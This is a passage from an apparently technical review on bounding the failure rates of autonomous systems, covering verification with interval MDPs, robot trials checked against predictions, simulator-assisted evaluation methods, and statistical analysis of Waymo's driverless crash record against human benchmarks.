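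Someone has to list the conditions in advance and collect data for each. If snow is not on the list, the method has no table for it, and dusk does not fit either of the two existing tables. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes such as dusk to future work. Every further division reduces the data behind each table. Dividing the original 11,108 pictures by five yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or low sun, would leave an average of 347 for each of the 32 combinations. Watson and colleagues advise taking their probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the descriptions of the aircraft and the car are so simplified.

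### Checking the environment model somewhere new

Even if nobody has listed the new conditions, an engineer can collect data in the new environment and check whether the old environment model fits. Peper and colleagues combine such a check with the calculation of the bound in a three-step procedure of abstraction, verification and validation. One of their two test cases is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A neural network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture.

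In the abstraction step, Peper and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 1,008 tiles. They placed the car in each tile, recorded 100 position estimates, and used the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a range for how often each size of error occurred. These ranges became the transition probabilities of an interval MDP with about 23,000 transitions.

In the verification step, a probabilistic model checker found the lowest probability, over everything the ranges allow, that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps. Peper and colleagues report a result of 0.9991 from each of two starting points. Both are easy because the car starts fast and close to the goal, which is at position 0.45. It started at 0.2 with the highest possible speed of 0.07 per step, or at 0.3 with a speed of 0.06, and could reach the goal in about four steps. The exercise normally begins near the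 bottom of the valley, around −0.5, so perception errors have far more steps to accumulate. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty with systems like this one, because the interval MDP tends to become too large or too pessimistic.

Their other test case shows the effect of tile size. In it, a simulated agent on a square field has to reach a waypoint whose position it estimates with some noise. When they reduced the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5, the guaranteed probability of success rose from 0.036 to 0.9998, although the agent had not changed.

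The validation step applies Bayesian statistics to new data, using a probability distribution for each unknown frequency and updating it as evidence arrives. For each tile, Peper and colleagues start with a distribution that treats all error frequencies as equally plausible, update it with the new data, and calculate the probability that the frequencies are within the old ranges. Suppose the old data put the frequency of some error between 2% and 12%. If the error occurs in 5 of 100 new pictures, the probability that its frequency is in that range is 97%. If it occurs in 15 of 100, the probability is 15%.

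Peper and colleagues then combine the results for the tiles into one figure for the whole system, but they do this differently in the theorem and in the experiments. According to the theorem, if the new environment fits the ranges with probability 1 − γ, the calculated safety bound holds there with that confidence. They present this as a guarantee for their most conservative method, which uses the lowest probability in any tile. In the experiments, however, they report the median tile, because tiles with little new data get very low probabilities even when nothing has changed.

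A median of 0.78 can occur when nearly half the tiles have a probability of zero, and the agent's route might go through all of those tiles. Even the lowest value overstates confidence in the bound, because the bound relies on every tile fitting its ranges at the same time and the procedure treats the tiles as independent. If each of the 576 tiles in the waypoint test had a probability of 99.9%, the probability that all of them fit would be 0.999^576, or 56%. For that probability to reach 95%, each tile would need about 99.99%.

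The original ranges have a similar weakness. Peper and colleagues divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the possible estimates in a tile, but not among the tiles, so in the mountain-car exercise we could expect up to about 50 of the 1,008 tiles to have a false range. Cleaveland and colleagues avoid this in their braking study by dividing the permitted chance of error among all the distance classes, which widens the ranges.

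Requiring every tile to fit may be stricter than is necessary for safety, since a false range does no harm in a tile the agent never enters. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating future checks on the tiles that carry most of the probability in the calculation. That would suit the bound better than a median, which gives every tile the same weight.

The median did detect large changes. In the waypoint test, it was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four unchanged environments and zero in ten changed ones. The agent succeeded if it got within 2 units of the waypoint. To create the changed environments, Peper and colleagues shifted the agent's estimate of the waypoint by 2.45 to 3 units, which reduced its success rate from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. They left out smaller shifts because they could not be certain whether those environments were still within the calculated range. The test therefore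 provides no evidence that the method would detect a change that raised the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

A simple count of successes would also have detected the ten large shifts. In the unchanged environments, the count also gave a much better bound. With about 1,000 runs and no failures, the 99% confidence interval for the success rate had a lower limit of 0.9947, while the interval MDP guaranteed only 0.5837. The interval MDP can still be worth building because it covers starting points and safety requirements that the runs did not test.

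The validation step uses data from the place where the agent will work to estimate the chance that the environment model is wrong, which Ord and colleagues could only guess. So far the estimates are high. Even the best median, 0.78, taken at face value, leaves a 22% chance that the ranges are wrong. Unless the engineer can limit how often the agent fails in that case, the total failure probability could be 22% or more, however small the calculated part is. For the mountain car, Peper and colleagues ran the validation step only on 50 new runs at the original noise level, so the figure of 0.9991 has not yet been tested in a new environment.

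## Robot experiments that compared prediction with outcome

Some research groups have compared a calculated or simulated result with what a physical robot did. These comparisons can reveal a specific mismatch and its cause, but we can't use them to estimate how often predictions fail in general, because researchers choose which robots to test and which results to publish. A surprising mismatch may be easier to publish than an agreement, and a company whose robot did worse than predicted has little reason to publish.

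### A racing car and its laser scanner

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested a small racing car that had to drive down a hallway and turn right. A neural network steered it using only the distances measured by a laser scanner. They claimed, without giving a probability, that from any starting point in a strip 20 centimetres wide, the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one corner.

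The environment model consisted of standard equations for a car with front steering and an exact geometric calculation of the distance from the scanner to the wall along each laser beam. The real scanner has 1,081 beams, but the verification program could handle only about 40, and most of the tests used 21. Even with fewer beams, the program had to cut the starting strip into slices half a centimetre wide or less, and each slice took more than an hour on average.

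The researchers trained twelve networks on 21 beams, half with the DDPG learning algorithm and half with the newer TD3. The program proved the claim for seven networks and ran out of time or crashed on the other five, which does not mean those five were unsafe. Each network then drove the real hallway ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The table counts the runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

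| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proved safe (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, no proof (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, proved safe (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, no proof (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

When the surfaces were covered, the networks with a proof drove safely in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the others in 45 of 50 (90%). These counts don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving in those runs. The covered runs suggest that the environment model was roughly right when there were few reflections. But the networks with a proof still crashed six times, and a proof that held in the real hallway would have ruled out any crashes.

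With the surfaces uncovered, a network's training algorithm predicted its safety much better than the proof did. How much work the proof took was also informative. The two DDPG networks that passed needed slices of 0.2 centimetres, while 0.5 centimetres was enough for the TD3 networks. Ivanov and colleagues take a need for thin slices as a sign that a network is sensitive to small changes in its input.

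The crashes happened because the scanner registers no obstacle when a laser beam bounces off a shiny surface, and the environment model did not include such events. The researchers then deleted five beams at random near the corner in their simulator. A network that had crashed in all ten uncovered runs was safe in 24% of simulated runs, and two that had been safe in nine of ten were safe in 75% and 83%. The simulator therefore ranked the networks in about the right order, but its safety rates were still only rough. Knowing the cause did not immediately enable the researchers to train a network that tolerated the missing beams.

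Later work on the same car modeled the scanner differently. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) estimated risk from sampled runs and added uniform random noise to each simulated beam, a milder fault than a beam that disappears. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) used real scans and treated the reflected beams as noise chosen by an opponent.

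### Handing over a table leg

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), Webster, Western and colleagues applied model checking, simulation and physical trials to one task, in which a humanoid robot called BERT 2 picks up a table leg and holds it out to a person. The robot lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. The researchers set two possible requirements, a success rate of 95% for a factory and 60% for a laboratory.

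They first described the task as a Markov model in PRISM, guessing that each sensor would be right 95% of the time. The calculated success rate was 99.9995%. In simulation the robot succeeded in only 80 of 100 attempts, mainly because it sometimes dropped the leg, which the PRISM model did not include. Then ten volunteers each took the leg from the real robot ten times, and 88 of the 100 handovers succeeded. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that result is about 80% to 94%, so the robot failed the factory requirement that the PRISM calculation had predicted it would easily meet.

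Seven of the twelve failures came from the pressure sensor, three from the hand-location sensor and two from the grip. Webster and colleagues corrected the PRISM version one step at a time.

| PRISM version | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| Guessed sensor errors, drawn afresh at every reading | 99.9995% |
| Measured sensor errors, drawn afresh at every reading | 99.9995% |
| Measured sensor errors, drawn once per handover | 90.0% |
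| Grip failures added | 88.2% |
| Software crashes added | 88.0% |

Adding the measured error rates barely changed the calculated failure probability, because the model treated errors as independent and let the robot take readings for up to 100 seconds, so a correct reading would soon follow a wrong one. In the real trials, the pressure sensor missed people who pulled gently, and taking more readings did not help. Drawing the errors once per handover, rather than at each reading, raised the calculated failure probability from about 5 in a million to 1 in 10. The model of the taxiing aircraft also assumed independent errors at every step, but there was no real aircraft to compare it with.

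The researchers took the failure rates from the same 100 handovers, so the final 88.0% is not a prediction, despite the close agreement. Multiplying the corresponding success rates has to give roughly the original result (0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 = 0.882). They also tuned the simulator to those trials, for example by lowering the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error, after which 439 of 500 simulated attempts (87.8%) succeeded. Testing how well either the calculation or the simulator predicts outcomes would require new volunteers. Two of the ten people accounted for seven of the twelve failures, which could be chance or could mean that another ten people would get a noticeably different result.

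In one of the 500 simulated runs, the robot's control program crashed while waiting for its motion planner, which had not happened in the physical trials. A fault that occurs once in 500 handovers has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100, so the physical trials could easily have missed it. Webster and colleagues could not tell whether the crash would ever happen on the real robot, and cautiously included it in the calculation.

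Another mismatch came from how readiness was defined. The robot was required to hand over the leg if the person was ready. In simulation, it met this requirement all 446 times, because the checking program counted a person as ready only when the sensors agreed. On the real robot, people judged readiness by watching, and the requirement was not met in 10 of 98 cases.

### An underwater vehicle that stayed in software

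*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu et al., 2018) estimates transition probabilities for an underwater vehicle that finds and turns valves. The researchers used PRISM to generate all 50 missions in the experiments, although the abstract mentions data from a real deployment. They assumed the probabilities behind these missions, using information from a real underwater project as a guide. The study therefore tests whether the method recovers the assumed probabilities, and does not compare its estimates with the behaviour of a vehicle at sea.

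The method is still useful for anyone who has such data. For common events, the engineer gives a range for the probability and a range for how many observations that estimate should count as. Suppose the engineer thinks a vehicle in muddy water returns to normal operation with probability 0.1 to 0.4 per step, and counts this estimate as 100 to 300 observations. If the vehicle recovers in 30 of the next 100 steps, the range narrows to between 0.15 and 0.375. If it recovers in 80, the range widens to between 0.275 and 0.60, which is a sign that the new environment differs from the old one. Zhao and colleagues describe this use, but all their simulated missions had the same underlying probabilities.

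Catastrophic failures need different treatment because the data normally contain none. Here the engineer states only a probability θ that such a failure is impossible, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. After n steps in muddy water without a catastrophe, the expected probability of one at the next step is at most

(1 − θ) / (θ(n + 1)) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ

With θ = 0.9 and n = 1,250, this is about 0.00003. Zhao and colleagues obtained a similar figure, 0.000032, when they had assumed a value of 0.00001. But if the engineer had given the vehicle only a 50% chance of being free of such failures, the same failure-free record would give a figure nine times higher.

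### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Robot arms controlled by neural networks have made the shortage of physical trials more pressing. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), practical constraints often limit an evaluation to 10 to 60 trials. Since 2025, several groups have tried to learn more from these few physical trials by adding simulated ones.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run some trials twice, once on a real robot arm and once in a simulated copy of the same scene. The average difference between the real and simulated results estimates the simulator's bias, and they add it to the average of a much larger set of simulated trials.

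In one experiment, a network trained only to put a tomato on a plate had to do the same with other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. A complete success scored 1, and partial successes scored less. On 60 objects the real arm averaged 0.246 and the simulator 0.188, so the simulator was too low by 0.058. It averaged 0.174 on 700 further objects. The corrected estimate is

0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232

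The 60 real scores alone also give an unbiased estimate, 0.246, but pairing them with simulated scores gives a more precise one. Real scores varied a lot from object to object (a variance of 0.104), while the difference between real and simulated scores varied less (0.054), so the 60 objects gave a more precise estimate of the difference than of the real score itself. Pairing reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Matching that precision with real trials alone would have taken at least 80 objects, so pairing cut the number of real objects needed by over 25%. The real arm made five attempts at each object, so even the reduced test took 300 attempts.

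The saving was over 20% for π0, a general-purpose AI model for controlling robots, when the objects started from any of four positions. When the researchers left out the hardest position, there was no saving. The arm's average score was then 0.983, and its scores varied so little that subtracting the simulator's scores raised the variance from 0.014 to 0.029.

The guarantee also requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same population as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching digital copies, so they used about 2,100 objects from a separate digital library. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The correction therefore lowers the estimate from the measured 0.825 to 0.777. If the library objects are harder than those the robot will encounter in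 use, the lower estimate is wrong, and pairing would not reveal this.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a related method that gives the simulator less weight when it agrees poorly with reality. With unlimited simulation, the share of real trials still needed is

1 − ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between paired real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.7 would nearly halve the number of trials and a correlation of 0.3 would save only 9%. This is more generous than the savings that Badithela and colleagues report, partly because their intervals are valid for small samples. When they tried the Sim2Val intervals on artificial cases with known answers, the intervals could contain the true average less often than they should.

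The best result in *Sim2Val* came from recorded drives, for the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections. The correlation between simulated and real values was 0.995, and 138 paired recordings were as informative as 807 real ones alone. The simulator rebuilt each scene from the recording of the real drive, which probably helps explain the close agreement.

The same method saved no real runs on a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands, where the correlation between simulated and real error was 0.07 over 200 paired runs. The researchers then used 50 of the pairs to train a small program that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and by their formula 145 paired runs could now replace 200 real ones. However, the 50 training runs also used the real robot, so the total was 195. The measured variance fell by about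 6%, which a dozen extra runs would also have achieved. Reusing the trained program for later tests, where possible, would save more runs.

### Agreement on rankings

Other groups replace the physics simulator with an AI model that generates video of what the robot would see after each movement. *RoboWorld* (2026) used one to rerun the comparisons behind a real-world leaderboard of robot-control networks. Over 4,186 simulated attempts, the networks' scores correlated at 0.989 with the real leaderboard, among the closest agreements reported.

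This correlation concerns the networks' relative scores and does not establish any failure rate. If three networks succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on the real robot and 60%, 50% and 40% in the simulator, the correlation is perfect but every simulated rate is 30 percentage points too low. Simulators do make such errors, in both directions. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that two video simulators made tasks easier than they were for the real arm, though it used only five real runs for each network on each task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes another simulator that underestimates success because it models contact and motion inaccurately.

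Researchers may not need a simulator if they only want to know which of two networks is better. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a test that scores how far the robot got with a task instead of recording success or failure, and cuts the number of real trials by about 45%. The test compares average progress, so it doesn't bound a failure rate.

### Betting on the next trial

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators without pairing simulated trials with real ones. Its intervals remain valid however bad the simulators are, as long as the real trials are a fair sample of the conditions of use. The method builds on an earlier one for single estimates, from *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026).

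To test whether a robot's true success rate could be one half, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against that rate before each real trial, at odds that would be fair if the rate were correct. If the simulators suggest a 90% success rate, the method chooses a bet that multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8 after a success and by 0.2 after a failure. Six successes in a row turn 1 unit into 34. If the true rate were one half, the chance of ever reaching 20 units would be at most 1 in 20, so after the gambler reaches 34 we can reject that rate at 95% confidence. The program repeats this test for every possible rate, and the rates it cannot reject form the confidence interval.

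The simulators affect only the size and direction of the bets. If the simulators are wrong, the gambler tends to lose money and the interval stays wide. As with confidence sequences, the tester can look at the results after every trial and stop at any time.

Chen and Weng tested this on a humanoid robot following commands, a four-legged robot struck by a pendulum and a wheeled robot positioning its arm. Across these and some artificial tests, their intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of nine other methods, 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer, and 10% narrower with ten or fewer. The nine did not include the paired method of Badithela and colleagues. In two of the three robot tests, the "simulators" were collections of assumed score distributions that did not model the robot. On the humanoid, three physics simulators did about as well overall as far larger collections of score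 distributions, so realistic simulation may account for less of the improvement than expected.

### Failures too rare for the trials

None of these methods can establish a very low failure rate from a few dozen trials. Pairing real trials with simulated ones would require an almost perfect simulator. When each trial either succeeds or fails, the variance of the real results is about equal to the failure rate, if failures are rare. The variance of the differences between real and simulated results is about equal to the share of trials in which the two disagree. The correction used by Badithela and colleagues therefore helps only if disagreements are rarer than failures. For a robot that fails once in a million trials, a simulator that disagreed with it once in 100,000 would make the estimate worse. Sixty pairs without a disagreement would only show, at 95% confidence, that disagreements occur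 in less than about 5% of trials. Luo and colleagues say that their method covers average performance and may miss safety problems in the extremes.

When a gambler bets against a claimed failure rate p, the largest permitted bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − p) after each trial without a failure. With p = 1 in 1,000, the gambler needs 2,995 such trials to reach 20 units, exactly as many as a tester needs without a simulator. With p = 1 in a million, the gambler needs about three million. A handover by BERT 2 lasts roughly half a minute, so the robot would have to work day and night for almost three years without a single failure.

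## Bounds drawn from miles driven

A company whose driverless cars already carry passengers can bound the cars' failure rate without a simulator by counting miles and crashes. Miles driven on real streets include pedestrians, glare and careless drivers in their natural proportions. The usual calculation treats every mile as an independent trial with the same failure probability, so it assumes that neither the cars nor the streets change.

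### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The calculation is the one behind the lane-keeping robot's 2,995 clean trips, with miles in place of trips. For 95% confidence, the number of miles without a death, n, has to satisfy

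(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

The rule of three gives the same answer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles, and after two deaths to about 578 million.

Estimating the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. To estimate a rate near the human one to within 20%, testers would have to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale. A few million miles without a reported injury would be enough to bound the injury rate, because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

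### Starting from an opinion

The RAND calculation leaves out what engineers know about the car before it reaches the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, add some of that knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference, which they first applied to driverless cars in 2019. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and when there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. As with the underwater vehicle's catastrophic failures, the assessor instead states only a probability θ, here that the car meets an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit on the failure rate of any real car. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with these statements gives the least confidence in the claim.

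For a record without deaths, the worst prior has only two points. It puts probability θ on ε itself, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above the claimed limit p, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose p is the human rate, ε is a hundred times lower, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the goal. The odds start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. That takes

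n = ln(2.11) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

which is a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles. Someone who starts at 50% needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND, and someone who starts at 95% needs none at all. The saving therefore comes entirely from θ, and the method is not conservative about θ itself. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of safety faults. They have in mind cars with a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can check by conventional means. A car that relies entirely on neural networks would have a much weaker case for 90%.

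A death greatly increases the miles the method requires. The worst prior then moves the optimistic 90% from ε down to the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a death counts most heavily against a belief that the car is nearly perfect. By their formula, the miles needed for the same claim rise from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the figure would be about 920 million, so much of the increase depends on the choice of floor, even though the floor seems too small to matter.

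### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. It reports a rate of 0.01 crashes involving death or serious injury per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets.

The 0.01 is rounded so heavily that it could mean two, three or four crashes. Waymo also states that its rate is 94.82% below the benchmark, or 55 fewer crashes. Human drivers would therefore have had 55 / 0.9482 = 58 such crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had 3. The same arithmetic works for each area.

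| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Serious crashes implied for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32.6 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 |
| All | 271.3 | 58 | 3 |

The exact Poisson interval is the counterpart of the Clopper–Pearson interval for events that occur independently at a constant average rate. With three crashes observed, the 95% interval for the expected number is 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives about 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles, and even the upper end is less than a sixth of the benchmark.

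The count may still rise, because a crash enters this category only when a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and Waymo marks the severity as unknown until it obtains the report. According to Waymo's account, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo from behind in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in June 2026, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. Phoenix's figures imply only one serious crash, which is probably a fatal one from 2025, so the Scottsdale crash may be missing. Even if the true total were ten instead of three, the upper end of the interval would be only 0.068.

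Waymo counts the worst injury to anyone in the whole crash sequence, whoever was at fault. In July 2026, after the period covered, a car in Los Angeles hit and injured a pedestrian before swerving into a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). That could become the first serious crash in the Los Angeles row.

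### What the record shows about deaths

At least two of the crashes in these areas killed someone. In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, killing one person, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability. That September in Tempe, near Phoenix, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian, and a second car then hit the motorcyclist and drove away (Boing Boing, 2025). A third death occurred in Dallas, outside the five areas, after June 2026. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of an empty Waymo, according to Alvarez (2026) in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

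Dropping these crashes because other drivers caused them would be unfair, since the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong. RAND's 1.09 is a poor comparison because it counts deaths, covers the whole country and includes freeways. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides a better one. It counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

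At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo had two known ones. A driver with the same rate would have two or fewer by chance about 6% of the time, so the record suggests a lower fatality rate than human drivers' but just misses the usual 95% standard. If the remaining serious crash was also fatal, that probability rises to 15%. The comparison is approximate because the institute's data end in 2024 and do not include Atlanta. Waymo gives no separate fatality rate and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one.

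### How fair the comparison is

Waymo built its benchmark from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, then gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because serious crashes are nearly four times as frequent per mile in the San Francisco benchmark as in the Phoenix one. It does not account for time of day, because the human mileage figures are only annual averages. For serious crashes, though, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the true human rate to fall inside Waymo's interval.

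Under-reporting has more effect on the broader category of crashes with any reported injury, where Waymo's rate is 0.67 per million miles and the benchmark is 3.77. By a national estimate, human drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the benchmark. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%. Waymo made no such correction for serious crashes, so that comparison, if anything, understates its advantage.

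The analysis leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a Waymo stopped abruptly and a cyclist swerved into a truck to avoid it, the crash would not count. Police data omit untouched vehicles too, so the exclusion keeps the comparison consistent, but it means the 0.032 does not bound all the harm the cars might cause.

Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because there is nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared federal crash reports from all driverless operators with a national sample of human crashes. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones injured someone. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion, from 0.67 to about 1.04, it would still be 72% below the benchmark. Crashes that set off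 an airbag in any vehicle depend less on who is inside, and Waymo has 82% fewer of those.

### Checks from outside the company

Teoh and colleagues did their own count of crashes through 2024, using the reports that operators must file with the federal road safety regulator. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. Crashes known to have injured someone were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own result.

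The overall figure combines cities with very different results. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that result is based on only two crashes in just over half a million miles, so the true rate there could have been anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

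Judging crashes by the operators' descriptions can undercount those serious enough to report. Teoh and colleagues found that 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor to report did involve the police. If 16% of Waymo's 308 minor crashes also belonged in the count, its advantage would fall from 68% to 44%. When Jang used a language model to sort the descriptions, it classed 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment as not worth reporting, because the descriptions never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by checking the separate airbag entry in each report.

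Insurance claims can also be used to estimate bounds. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that found nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, reductions of 88% and 92% compared with human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 25 bodily injury claims over the same distance, so even a count as small as two supports a reduction of at least 71%. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study in collaboration with Waymo, so it is only partly independent.

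All these rates depend on mileage that Waymo reports itself, since no national rule requires operators to disclose it. Jang's comparison of crash types avoids this problem because it doesn't use mileage. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. This suggests that the cars rarely cause such crashes, but the comparison could overstate their advantage if their braking makes other drivers hit them more often.

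### New software, new cities, new weather

Waymo keeps changing its software, so the 271.3 million miles cover many different releases. The company pools them all, arguing that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Both points are true, but a pooled rate cannot show that the latest release is as safe as the average one.

Whether one software release drives enough miles to show that it is safer than human drivers depends on the kind of crash. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. If one release had driven all of them without a serious crash, the upper limit on its serious-crash rate would be 0.03 per million miles, far below the human benchmark. With no fatal crashes over the same distance, the upper limit on its fatal-crash rate would be 3 per 100 million miles, which is above the human figure of 2.2. At this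 pace, a company that replaces its software every six months could never show from one release's miles alone that its fatality rate is below the human one.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the miles already driven can support a claim about a new release or a new city. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million clean miles of their earlier example in city A, and the company moves it to city B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous than A, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in A. Even with unlimited clean driving in A, their formula would still require about 160 million miles in B, because driving in A can't reduce the assessor's 20% doubt about whether B is more dangerous.

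Insurers have to set a price for B anyway. Jang's paper on pricing, from June 2026, adapts credibility theory, the method they use when a customer has too short a claims history. The estimate for a city is

Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average rate)

where Z is between 0 and 1 and grows with experience. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes of any severity over an estimated 116 million miles, an average of 5.59 per million. Phoenix had a rate of 2.90 and a Z of 0.455, so its estimate is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59, or 4.37. Austin, with only 7 million miles, had a Z of 0.115. A Poisson interval for Phoenix alone would run from about 2.4 to 3.4, which excludes 4.37. Jang gives the city's own record less weight because crash rates varied between software versions and calendar quarters by more than chance would explain under a constant rate.

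Phoenix's 2.90 is probably too low. Jang had no mileage by city for the period and divided the total according to each city's share of all miles through December 2025. Phoenix's share was 40%, but Waymo's later figures imply that it supplied only about a quarter of the miles in the following six months.

For cities with no record, Jang trained a program to measure how similar places are, based on their roads, population and past crashes. Boston resembled San Francisco, and Denver resembled Austin and Phoenix.

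| City | Median prediction (crashes per million miles) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.045 to 11.3 |

The upper end of the predicted range for Miami is about 250 times the lower end. The medians also look too low, since the four real cities had between 2.9 and 10.2 crashes per million miles. The predictions seem to leave out the effect of the software version, even though Jang estimates that the version behind most of the crashes multiplies the rate by about six.

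Jang tested the method by hiding each of the four real cities in turn and predicting it from the other three. Allowing rates to differ between cities predicted far better than assuming one rate everywhere, but using the learned similarities between cities predicted no better than treating all cities as equally alike. Jang's simulations needed about twelve cities to reliably detect an advantage from using the similarities, even when the similarities were correct by design. So far, there is little evidence about which earlier city best predicts a new one.

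Waymo's comparison includes no freeway driving or snow, so the risk in those conditions is even harder to bound. About 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the institute's data happened on interstates and freeways. The cities in Waymo's figures get no appreciable snow, and even rain can expose a fault that years of mostly dry driving did not. According to a May 2026 letter from the regulator, NHTSA, 3,791 Waymo driving systems were recalled because they might drive into standing water.

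Waymo's large margin over human drivers leaves some room for a higher crash rate on snow. Suppose a tenth of its future miles were on snow and the rest had a rate of 0.032 serious crashes per million miles, the top of the present interval. The rate on snow would have to be about 1.8, almost nine times the current human benchmark of 0.21, to bring the overall rate up to that benchmark. The 0.032 bound has no such margin. If the rate elsewhere were already that high, any higher rate on snow would push the overall rate above the bound, and the 271.3 million miles can't be used to estimate the rate on snow.

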